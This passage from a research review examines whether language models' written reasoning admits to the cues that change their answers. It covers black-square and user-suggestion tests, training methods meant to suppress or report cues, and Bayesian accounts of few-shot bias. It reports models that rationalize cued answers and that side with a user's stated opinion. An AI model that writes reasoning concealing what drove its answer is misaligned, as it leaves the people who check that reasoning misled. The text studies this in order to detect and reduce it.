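In a longer example, QwQ had to name the step of an advertising campaign in which a couple put up a yard sign for a candidate. It went through all four options and chose "participation". It then mentioned the square next to "legitimacy", argued that yard signs make a candidate look more credible, and changed its answer. Without the sentences about the square, a reader would see only an ordinary argument for "legitimacy".

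The reasoning models also often wrote two to five times as much as the ordinary ones, so they might have credited the square because they discussed everything in the prompt. Their precision scores are evidence against this. Among the answers that credited the square, the share that had really changed was 88% for the Gemini reasoning model, 87% for QwQ and 68% for R1.

Replacing the black square with a white one gave similar rates, between 14% and 32%. Chua and Evans included this version because the black-square test had been public since 2024 and could have been in the models' training data.

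They also tested a prompt that warned that some labels might be wrong and included the new question as an example with a wrong answer. When the reasoning models copied that answer, they credited the example in 14% to 49% of cases, compared with at most 2% for the ordinary models. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

### Why the reasoning omits the cue

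One possible cause is training on human preferences. A reward model scores complete responses, including the reasoning, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model has no information that a cue changed the answer. A response that works out (A) and then chooses (C) because of a square looks confused, while one that only gives reasons for (C) looks competent. Training could therefore favour the second response even though it leaves out the cue that caused the answer.

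Chua and Evans tested this with GPT-4o in place of a reward model. They had each reasoning model answer the same questions ten times and looked for pairs of responses that gave the same answer but only one of which credited the cue. GPT-4o rated each response separately for how well it followed the user's instructions. For the black square, the response that didn't credit the cue received the higher rating in 86% of the Gemini pairs and 95% of the Qwen pairs, excluding ties. DeepSeek-R1 produced no usable pairs for this cue.

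The size of this preference is uncertain because the overall figures in the paper's text, 63% to 71%, are too low to be consistent with the separate results for individual cues. GPT-4o is also only a substitute for the reward models that developers used. The result makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't establish that such training caused models to leave the cues unmentioned.

R1's training, by contrast, mainly rewarded correct final answers to maths and coding problems, regardless of the reasoning. This removes a penalty for admissions but doesn't directly reward them. Chua and Evans suggest that writing down every relevant consideration may help a model reach the right answer, and that the model then does the same with cues. A model can also pick up some of this habit by imitation. A 70-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses credited the square 9%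 of the time, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary Llama of that size. Telling the ordinary models to include all relevant factors made no significant difference.

Another explanation is that the cue makes an option more likely before the reasoning begins, and the model then writes reasoning to fit it. Chua and colleagues found signs of this when they read GPT-3.5's reasoning on MMLU questions. In 24.1% of the responses, the reasoning led to a biased answer but was incoherent. In one, the model wrote that a falling stock of capital goods was unlikely to produce economic growth but then chose that option as the best source of growth, so the written argument can't have produced the answer.

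Another 27.2% of the responses were biased but coherent. In one, GPT-3.5 argued that a falling stock of capital goods could mean that firms were investing in newer and more efficient technology. Such responses are harder to catch because a reader who doesn't already know the answer might accept them.

One of their training experiments also supports this explanation. They trained GPT-3.5 to resist a user's suggested answer, including the suggestion only in prompts that asked for an answer without reasoning. The effect of the black square on answers with reasoning then fell from 52 points to 27. It fell to 34 in a control model with similar extra training but no biased prompts, so a fairly small part of the drop came from learning to resist the suggestion. Still, the result suggests that biased direct answers and biased reasoning have a common source.

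This explanation doesn't fit every case. In the yard-sign example, QwQ first argued for the unmarked option and only later switched to the one marked with the square. The two explanations are also compatible, since a model might write reasoning to fit a favoured answer and training might then reward that reasoning for sounding convincing.

How often models mention a cue also depends on the type of cue. The same three reasoning models credited a Stanford professor's opinion in 47% to 68% of switched answers, far more often than they credited the square. Chua and Evans speculate that training makes some reasons more acceptable to mention than others. A professor's opinion is at least some evidence about the answer, but a square is evidence only if the examples have given it a meaning.

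### Training a model to ignore the cue

If a cue no longer changes the answer, the reasoning doesn't need to mention it. Chua and colleagues developed bias-augmented consistency training to stop cues from changing answers. They gave GPT-3.5 ordinary questions and saved its reasoning and answers. They then added a biasing sentence to each question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be (B), and trained the model to produce the saved response to the biased prompt.

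The method needs no correct answers, because the model's own unbiased response is the target. The researchers picked the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes the one the model had already chosen. If the suggestion had always been wrong, the model might have learned to avoid suggested options instead of ignoring suggestions. The researchers used 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses, half without reasoning, and added 10,000 ordinary instructions and responses to preserve the model's general abilities. The control model had the same kind of training, but with unbiased prompts.

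All the biased training prompts contained a user's suggestion, and the researchers tested the model on new tasks and on other biases. Except for position bias, each figure below is the percentage-point increase in biased answers over an unbiased prompt. For position bias, it is the percentage of verdicts that changed when two responses swapped places.

| Bias | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
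|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Black square | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Results of bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Position of two responses | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The effect of the square fell by 31 points, from 52 to 21, although the model had never seen squares in training. But the control accounts for 18 points of that drop, which leaves 13 for the biased prompts. With the square present, the trained model's accuracy was 41.4%, about 18 points below its accuracy without the square. The bias from the results of the bets, which came purely from a pattern in the examples, fell by only nine points.

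The failure on position is the most relevant to the patterns in this report. In this test, the model compared two responses to a request, then compared them again in the opposite order. The bias tested here is closer to selection bias than to an answer-position pattern, because it doesn't come from examples. Chua and colleagues suggest that training didn't help because the prompt contains no added text that the model could learn to ignore. They also couldn't use their method to train on this bias directly, because every list of options has an order, so no version of the prompt is unbiased.

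Always-(A) examples contain no added text either, so learning to ignore a user's suggestion might not help much with them. But they have an unbiased counterpart, the same examples with the correct options spread over the letters. Consistency training could therefore target this pattern directly by pairing always-(A) prompts with responses to the balanced ones, though Chua and colleagues didn't try this.

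Consistency training doesn't teach a model to report a cue. The model wrote all the target responses without seeing the cue, so none of them mentions it. After training, the model still chose the wrong option marked with a square 33.7% of the time, well above the 12.5% baseline. The researchers checked 30 of these answers by hand, and none gave the square as a reason. Training reduces the number of misleading explanations because the cue changes fewer answers, but the remaining explanations are just as misleading as before.

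### Training a model to report the cue

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, take the opposite approach. They reward the model for reasoning that reveals whether a cue changed its answer, and they don't penalize it for following the cue. The following invented figures, for 100 questions, illustrate the difference between the two goals:

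| Model | Answers changed by the cue | Changed answers that credit it | Silent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Trained to ignore the cue | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Trained to report the cue | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The cue causes the fewest errors in the second model, but that model's verbalization rate is zero. The third model follows the cue as often as before, but a reader can spot most of the affected answers. Someone who only wants correct answers would prefer the second model, while someone who checks the reasoning for signs of trouble might prefer the third.

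Counterfactual Simulation Training starts with a model's response to a question that contains a cue. Another language model, the simulator, reads the question, reasoning and answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. If the reasoning says the model would have chosen (A) but is deferring to a professor who favours (B), the simulator can easily predict (A).

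When the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning. For an answer that the cue changed, the new version argues for the original choice, states that the cue is the reason for changing it, and ends with the cued answer. For an answer that the cue didn't change, it says so. The copy makes up to ten attempts, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the faithful version more likely and the unfaithful one less likely, by minimizing

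loss = −R ln p(faithful) − 0.4 R ln(1 − p(unfaithful))

Here p is the probability the model gives each response, and R is a weight. Hase and Potts set R to 5 for reasoning that made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction. They repeat the process for up to six rounds.

They measure success with the geometric mean of two rates:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator flags as cue-driven, and specificity is the share of unaffected answers that it does not flag. A simulator that flagged every answer or none would score perfectly on one measure but zero on the other, so its G-mean would be zero.

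On four datasets, training raised the G-mean of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 31 to 48 points. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms in less than 3% of unaffected cases. The gains extended to cues that the model hadn't seen in training. When Hase and Potts told another model, Qwen3-235B, how the test worked, its G-mean rose by about 11 points, compared with 36 points after training.

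They also compared Counterfactual Simulation Training with verbalization fine-tuning, which Turpin and other colleagues proposed in 2025. Verbalization fine-tuning rewrites reasoning that omits the cue so that it mentions the cue, then trains the model on the result. It raised the G-mean on MMLU by 5 points, compared with 27 points for Counterfactual Simulation Training. Unlike verbalization fine-tuning, Counterfactual Simulation Training also trains the model not to attribute its answer to a cue that had no effect.

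One of their examples shows that a model's reasoning can mention a cue without acknowledging that it influenced the answer. A user asked whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion in its reasoning, then agreed with her on the grounds that the offence was minor. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match her view. Only the reasoning after training lets a reader predict that the model would have disagreed with her if she hadn't given her opinion.

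The training changed how the model reasons as well as whether it reports using the cue, so the new text may not accurately describe how the untrained model reached its answer. It may instead describe a new process in which the model uses the cue explicitly in its reasoning.

Rewarding admissions can make a model follow cues more often, because it can admit to a cue's influence only when the cue has changed its answer. With a weight of 5, larger models followed the cues about as often as before. Hase and Potts warn that higher weights can increase the cues' influence, while lower weights can sometimes reduce it and still improve detection.

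The method worked much less well on cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. The G-mean for these cues rose only from 53% to 57% in Qwen3-235B, although they changed the model's answers nearly as often as the other cues did. The method could have the same problem with few-shot biases, since some models shift away from the most recent label instead of towards it.

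Each cue in these experiments is a hint about a single question, such as a tick next to an option, a fake answer key or an expert's opinion, rather than a pattern that the model has to learn from several examples. The same training could use always-(A) examples in one prompt and balanced examples in the other, but the model would have to recognize which feature of its examples mattered. Hase and Potts saw that this can be difficult when they put the cue only in the second question, which the model couldn't see while writing its reasoning. The model then guessed at a cue to discuss, and a wrong guess gave the simulator no useful information. An always-(A) pattern is visible in the prompt, but so are the label counts, the order of the examples and many other features that might have affected the answer.

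## What the model takes the task to be

A model with one of these biases may have misunderstood its task, or it may have understood the task and answered wrongly for another reason. There are at least four accounts of these errors. The model may infer from the examples the hidden task that produced them. It may recognize a task it already knows and take little more from the examples than the format and the possible labels. It may copy labels whatever the task is. Or it may judge that the user wants the pattern continued, even when that leads to a false answer. These accounts can overlap, but they lead to different predictions about how label counts, order and answer positions affect the model's answers.

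### Inferring a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that most documents keep to one form. A biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that learns to continue such texts has to work out what kind of text it is reading, which they call the concept. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the same ability leads to "Polish". The prediction is an average over all the concepts that the prompt could come from:

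p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the second factor is proportional to the concept's prior (its plausibility before the model reads the prompt) times the probability of the prompt under that concept. As examples accumulate, the best-fitting concept outweighs the rest. Xie and colleagues prove that the answers then become as accurate as possible under certain assumptions, mainly that each example carries enough information about the concept to make up for the unnatural jumps between examples, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

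They also trained small networks on artificial texts generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. Networks trained on only one concept did not learn from examples, and the networks also failed on prompts built on new concepts. The networks were therefore choosing among tasks they already knew. Their accuracy also varied by 10% to 40% between different orders of the same four examples.

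### Three Positives and one Negative

A learner that infers the task should also learn from the label counts, so majority-label bias is not in itself a sign of misunderstanding. Suppose the learner assumes that each label is Positive with some fixed but unknown probability, and considers every value of that probability equally likely at the start. After n examples, k of them Positive, the probability that the next label is Positive is

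(1 + k) / (2 + n)

After P P P N, this gives Positive a probability of 4/6, or odds of 2 to 1, before the learner reads the new review. If the text of the review favours Negative by 3 to 1, the combined odds for Positive are 2/1 × 1/3 = 2/3. That is a probability of 0.4, so the answer is still Negative. The counts reverse the answer only if the review favours Negative by less than 2 to 1.

A learner whose prior is that prompt writers balance their labels might start as if it had seen nine examples of each. It would then give Positive a probability of 13/24, or 0.54, and the label counts in the prompt would hardly matter. The Bayesian account is therefore compatible with both the strong effect of label counts in the smallest GPT-3 and the weak effect in some later models, so label counts alone are a poor test of it.

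Coin flips allow a more direct comparison, because there is no input to classify. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often start with a biased expectation but broadly update as Bayes' rule requires. The flips also outweighed explicit statements about the coin's bias. In *BayesBench* (2026), which uses the formula above as its reference, models usually moved in the right direction over 100 flips, but smaller ones often stayed too close to one half and larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. Such overconfidence would exaggerate majority-label bias. If a model put Positive at 0.9 after P P P N, the text of a negative review would have to favour Negative by more than 9 to 1 for the model to label it correctly.

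### Why order needs another explanation

The formula contains the number of Positives but not their positions. This holds for any learner that treats the examples as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the examples are independent once the task is fixed, their joint probability is a product:

p(examples | task) = p(x₁, y₁ | task) × p(x₂, y₂ | task) × …

The order of the factors doesn't change their product, so P P P N and N P P P should lead to the same prediction. Yet after P P P N, the smallest GPT-3 answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. Half the reviews it classified were favourable, so it must have called almost four in five of the favourable ones Negative.

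*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a related requirement. Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial. If it then generates results for some unseen patients, its prediction for a further patient should stay the same on average, because the generated results add no information. The models passed when they generated only a few results, but their predictions drifted when they generated many. Falck and colleagues report violations in certain settings for Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

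However, a Bayesian learner doesn't have to treat examples as exchangeable. Texts change subject, so later examples may be better evidence of what comes next. If each step back in the prompt halves an example's weight, the three Positives in P P P N count for 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.875 and the Negative for 1. The formula then gives Positive a probability of (1 + 0.875) / (2 + 1.875) = 0.48, so Negative is slightly more likely. But even a learner that ignored everything except the last label would favour Negative by only 2 to 1, which a clearly favourable review should easily outweigh. A Bayesian learner would produce the GPT-3 result only if it expected labels to repeat much more often, or if it judged the reviews' sentiment poorly.

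*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that the models can still come close. Chlon and colleagues measure closeness as a model's extra loss, in bits, over the ideal predictor. After 256 binary symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's extra loss was only 0.020 bits per prediction, once they had mixed a small share of uniform guessing into its predictions. Few-shot prompts are much shorter than that. For prompts of any length, they put the extra loss below 0.2 bits, but only after averaging the predictions over different orders. With an extra loss of about 0.2 bits, a model could give Positive a probability of 0.41 when the ideal value is 0.67, which is enough to change the label.

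They trace the order effects to the positional encoding, the part of the network that represents each token's position. If that is right, recency bias may come from how transformers process sequences rather than from any inference about the task.

### Recognizing a known task

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much models learn from the pairing of inputs with labels. They used 16 examples per prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that "The cast is superb" might be labelled Negative. In models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, performance usually fell by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

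Other changes lowered performance more. When the labels were already random, replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by a further 3 to 16 points in most of the tested setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Showing only the inputs or only the labels was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly convey the possible labels, the kind of input and the format, while the ability to do the task comes from earlier training.

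A model that ignores how inputs are paired with labels can still pick up the label counts. Random labels hurt performance even less when Min and colleagues drew them in the dataset's true class proportions. If a model takes the label proportions from the prompt without connecting them to particular inputs, we would therefore expect majority-label bias. This can't be the whole explanation, because the medical-image models connected the label counts with patients' skin tone.

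Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate task recognition from task learning, the ability to acquire a new mapping from inputs to labels. They measured recognition using prompts with random labels, since a model can't learn the correct mapping from them. To measure learning, they used abstract labels such as 0 and 1, reassigned them to the classes in every prompt, and removed all descriptions of the task.

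On 16 datasets, accuracy with random labels hardly changed as models grew or prompts became longer. The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, was already about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose steeply with size. With only 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well with abstract labels as with ordinary, correct ones. The two abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that they compete during training, and that models with stronger competition were worse at learning from examples.

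Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute the claim that correct labels matter little. They measured the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. For film reviews, random labels in the prompt lowered the average log probability of the correct label in the largest Llama 2 by 0.51, equivalent to a drop in probability from 0.95 to 0.57, which would leave the model's answer unchanged. They add that the damage grows with model size and the number of examples, whereas Min and colleagues mostly tested models below 20 billion parameters, with 16 examples.

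Researchers tested models on a task that none could have met before, using private messages between two members of the research team and asking who had written each one. Nearly all the models did better than chance, so they must have learned something from the labels. Pan and colleagues concede that even such learning could be an advanced form of recognition, in which a model maps new labels onto concepts it already has. For instance, the models may have been familiar with the general task of guessing an author, even though these two people's writing styles were new to them.

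Kossen and colleagues also found a limit to this learning. When they swapped the labels of favourable and unfavourable reviews, the models did better than chance, but their uncertainty levelled off well above its usual value. An ideal learner should not get stuck like this. If it considered swapped labels 1,000 times less plausible than ordinary ones, and each example favoured the swap by 5 to 1, five examples would make the swap more plausible, because 5⁵ is 3,125. The levelling-off suggests that familiar tasks have an influence that more examples don't remove.

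In another test, the labelling rule changed halfway through the prompt. After equal numbers of examples with ordinary and swapped labels, the models tended to follow whichever rule had come last. Models can therefore favour a recent rule as well as a recent label. A learner that expects rules to change would do this, but so would a network that simply gives nearby text more weight.

### Copying labels and following the user

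A model can copy labels from the prompt without inferring what the task is. Attention heads that copy labels could produce both majority-label bias and recency bias, depending on where they attend.

Copying the labels of similar examples may look much like Bayesian inference, though. With equal attention to each label in P P P N, copying favours Positive by 3 to 1, while the Bayesian formula gives 2 to 1. Chlon and colleagues found that models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies. The difference was largest in short prompts, where raw frequencies assign zero probability to a label that hasn't yet appeared.

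A better way to separate inference from copying would be to tell the model how the author chose the examples. If the prompt said that the author had deliberately picked three favourable reviews, an ideal learner would stop treating the label counts as evidence about the next case, while simple copying would continue. Gupta and colleagues found that coin flips outweighed a stated bias, but this is only weak evidence of copying, because many flips that contradict a statement are also a good reason to doubt it.

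A model might also be able to produce the right answer but give another because it infers that the user wants that one. Chat models are trained to satisfy users, and people often give examples because they want a pattern continued. Chua and Evans quote responses in which some reasoning models give this explanation for choosing a wrong option that had been marked. This account fits models trained as assistants better than GPT-3, which had no such training. If it is correct, a request such as "ignore the position of the answers and choose the correct option" should largely remove the effect.

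### Ten questions with the answer (A)

Suppose a prompt contains ten solved four-option questions, all with the correct answer at (A). The rules "answer correctly" and "say (A)" fit the ten labels equally well. But the placement of the correct options is also evidence. If the prompt's author had placed the options at random, the probability of all ten correct ones being at (A) would be (1/4)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

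| What the author wants | How the author places the correct option | Probability of this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | At random | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Always (A) | At random | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| The correct answer | At (A) | 1 |
| Always (A) | At (A) | 1 |

The prompt therefore hardly helps a learner decide what the author wants, but it is strong evidence that the author placed the answers deliberately. Even if the learner started with odds of 10,000 to 1 against deliberate placement, the ten questions would shift them to about 105 to 1 in favour.

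A learner that still aims for the correct answer should then treat position as evidence. Extending the earlier formula to four letters gives (A) a probability of (1 + 10) / (4 + 10) = 11/14 for the next question and each other letter 1/14, so (A) starts with odds of 11 to 1 over (B). What happens next depends on how strongly the learner's knowledge favours (B):

| Knowledge favours (B) over (A) by | Combined odds | Answer |
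|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 91 to 1 for (B) | (B) |
| 100 to 1 | 9 to 1 for (B) | (B) |
| 3 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 for (A) | (A) |

The pattern should matter most on hard questions. On the photosynthesis question, nearly any model can rule out helium. A model that interprets the prompt simply as a request for (A) would choose (A) on easy questions too, so comparing easy and hard questions could distinguish the two accounts.

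None of the always-(A) studies sorted its questions by difficulty, so none tested the prediction directly. Two results fit the prediction, though both have other possible explanations. Accuracy fell more on tasks chosen for their difficulty, and in one study it fell less when the model could work through the question in writing.

The size of the effect suggests that models use the pattern less than this learner would. In the study with 14 examples, many questions had only two options, and for these the formula gives odds of 15 to 1 in favor of (A). The learner would switch to (A) whenever it had been less than 94% sure of the other option. A model that gets about 80% of such questions right should often be less sure than that, yet the pattern lowered its accuracy by only about 7 points when it answered without written reasoning. The model may have been overconfident or put little weight on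 the letters.

Si and colleagues came closest to testing how a model chooses between equally good rules. They balanced the labels, shuffled the examples and applied calibration to limit the effects of label counts and example order. On reviews, two GPT-3 models mostly followed sentiment rather than features such as length or punctuation. On tasks with pairs of texts, the base model tended to follow shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned model followed the intended task. Models can therefore follow different rules given the same examples, depending on their earlier training, as the hidden-task account implies.

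A strong preference was also hard to override. The instruction-tuned model kept following sentiment when told to use punctuation, and even when some examples ruled sentiment out. But these results can't be applied directly to always-(A) prompts, because both rules in the experiments depended on the content of the input and "Say (A)" does not.

### Whether nonsense labels refute Bayesian accounts

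*In-Context Fixation* presents two results as evidence against the hidden-task account. In the first, the five nonsense labels together received 42% to 67% of the probability. Liu argues that these labels don't match any coherent concept, so a Bayesian learner should treat them as uninformative and return to meaningful answers like "dog".

But a learner could infer that the answers come from this set of words. Eight nonsense labels are very strong evidence against "name the animal", which gives "foo" almost no chance. Suppose the learner expects labels to repeat but reserves some probability for new ones. A standard formula for the share of labels already seen is

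n / (n + α)

where n is the number of examples and a larger α means that new labels are more likely. With eight examples and α = 5, the five words get 62%, which is inside the reported range. When all eight labels were "foo", that word received over 92%, which would require an α below 0.7. A learner could infer this difference from the prompts themselves. In the mixed prompts, five of the eight labels were new when they appeared, compared with one of eight in the "foo" prompts.

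Because these values of α are chosen to fit the results, they show only that the results don't contradict Bayesian accounts in general. Such accounts can fit almost any result when the choice of prior is free, which is a weakness. The results with nonsense labels do count against a narrower version, in which a model chooses only among meaningful tasks. Xie and colleagues may not hold that version, since a concept in their theory is any regularity that generates text, and real documents contain many codes and invented names.

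The other result is that the middle layers favoured "dog" and later layers replaced it with "cat". Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the correct answer and then discard it. However, a Bayesian account describes what a system computes and leaves open the order in which the network combines the evidence. Suppose the middle layers have processed a description that favours "dog" by 100 to 1, or +4.6 in log-odds. If later layers add −6.0 from the labels, the total is −1.4 and the probability of "dog" falls to about 20%. A reading taken halfway would show "dog" because the network had not yet added the evidence from the labels. The preprint itself says it doesn't contest "computational-level descriptions", which are descriptions of this kind.

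The paper's finding that accuracy dropped sharply when an eighth "cat" replaced the only "dog" label has a simple Bayesian explanation. A single "dog" label rules out the task "always say cat", so replacing it removes the only evidence against that task. The effect of the "dog" label's position is much harder to explain, because a learner that ignores order can't respond to a single "dog" label only when it comes last.

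### Is this goal misgeneralization?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues an unintended goal in a situation where that goal and the intended one call for different actions. Suppose a program learns to play a game in which a coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. If the coin is later placed in the middle and the program skilfully runs past it to the right-hand end, it has kept its abilities but is pursuing the wrong goal. If it just stumbles into obstacles, it has lost its abilities.

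When the correct answer in every example is (A), or is always the marked option, two rules fit all the examples but give different answers to the new question. The model sometimes follows the unintended rule, and it can do so competently, for instance by arguing coherently for a false option. This resembles goal misgeneralization. That term usually refers to goals that a system acquires in training, and a prompt doesn't change the weights, but the examples here, like training, specify the task incompletely.

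The case against applying the term to majority-label and recency bias is stronger. The rule "give the most common label" doesn't even fit all the examples in P P P N. Calibration can often restore accuracy by moving a cut-off, so the model may still be judging sentiment, with a constant added to one label's score. The shift in label probabilities may be an error like that of a kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too high, with no goal behind it.

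Whether the always-(A) prompts produce goal misgeneralization depends on which account is right. If the model treats position as evidence, it still has the intended goal and has drawn a reasonable conclusion from a misleading prompt. If it infers that the user wants (A), it has misread the request while trying to fulfil it, which some people would call goal misgeneralization and others a misunderstanding. If it copies the letter, it may have no goal at all. The only clear case would be a model that has adopted the goal of saying (A) in place of answering correctly, and the small average effects give little reason to think this is common.

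A more demanding test would make the unintended rule harder to follow. The test could require the model to give the text of its chosen option in another language, without the letter, so that a raised probability for "(A)" would no longer be enough to produce the wrong answer. If the model still translated the first option, a simple bias towards one letter would be a poor explanation. The model could still be using position as evidence, so the test would also need easy questions, on which position should hardly matter to a model that is trying to answer correctly.
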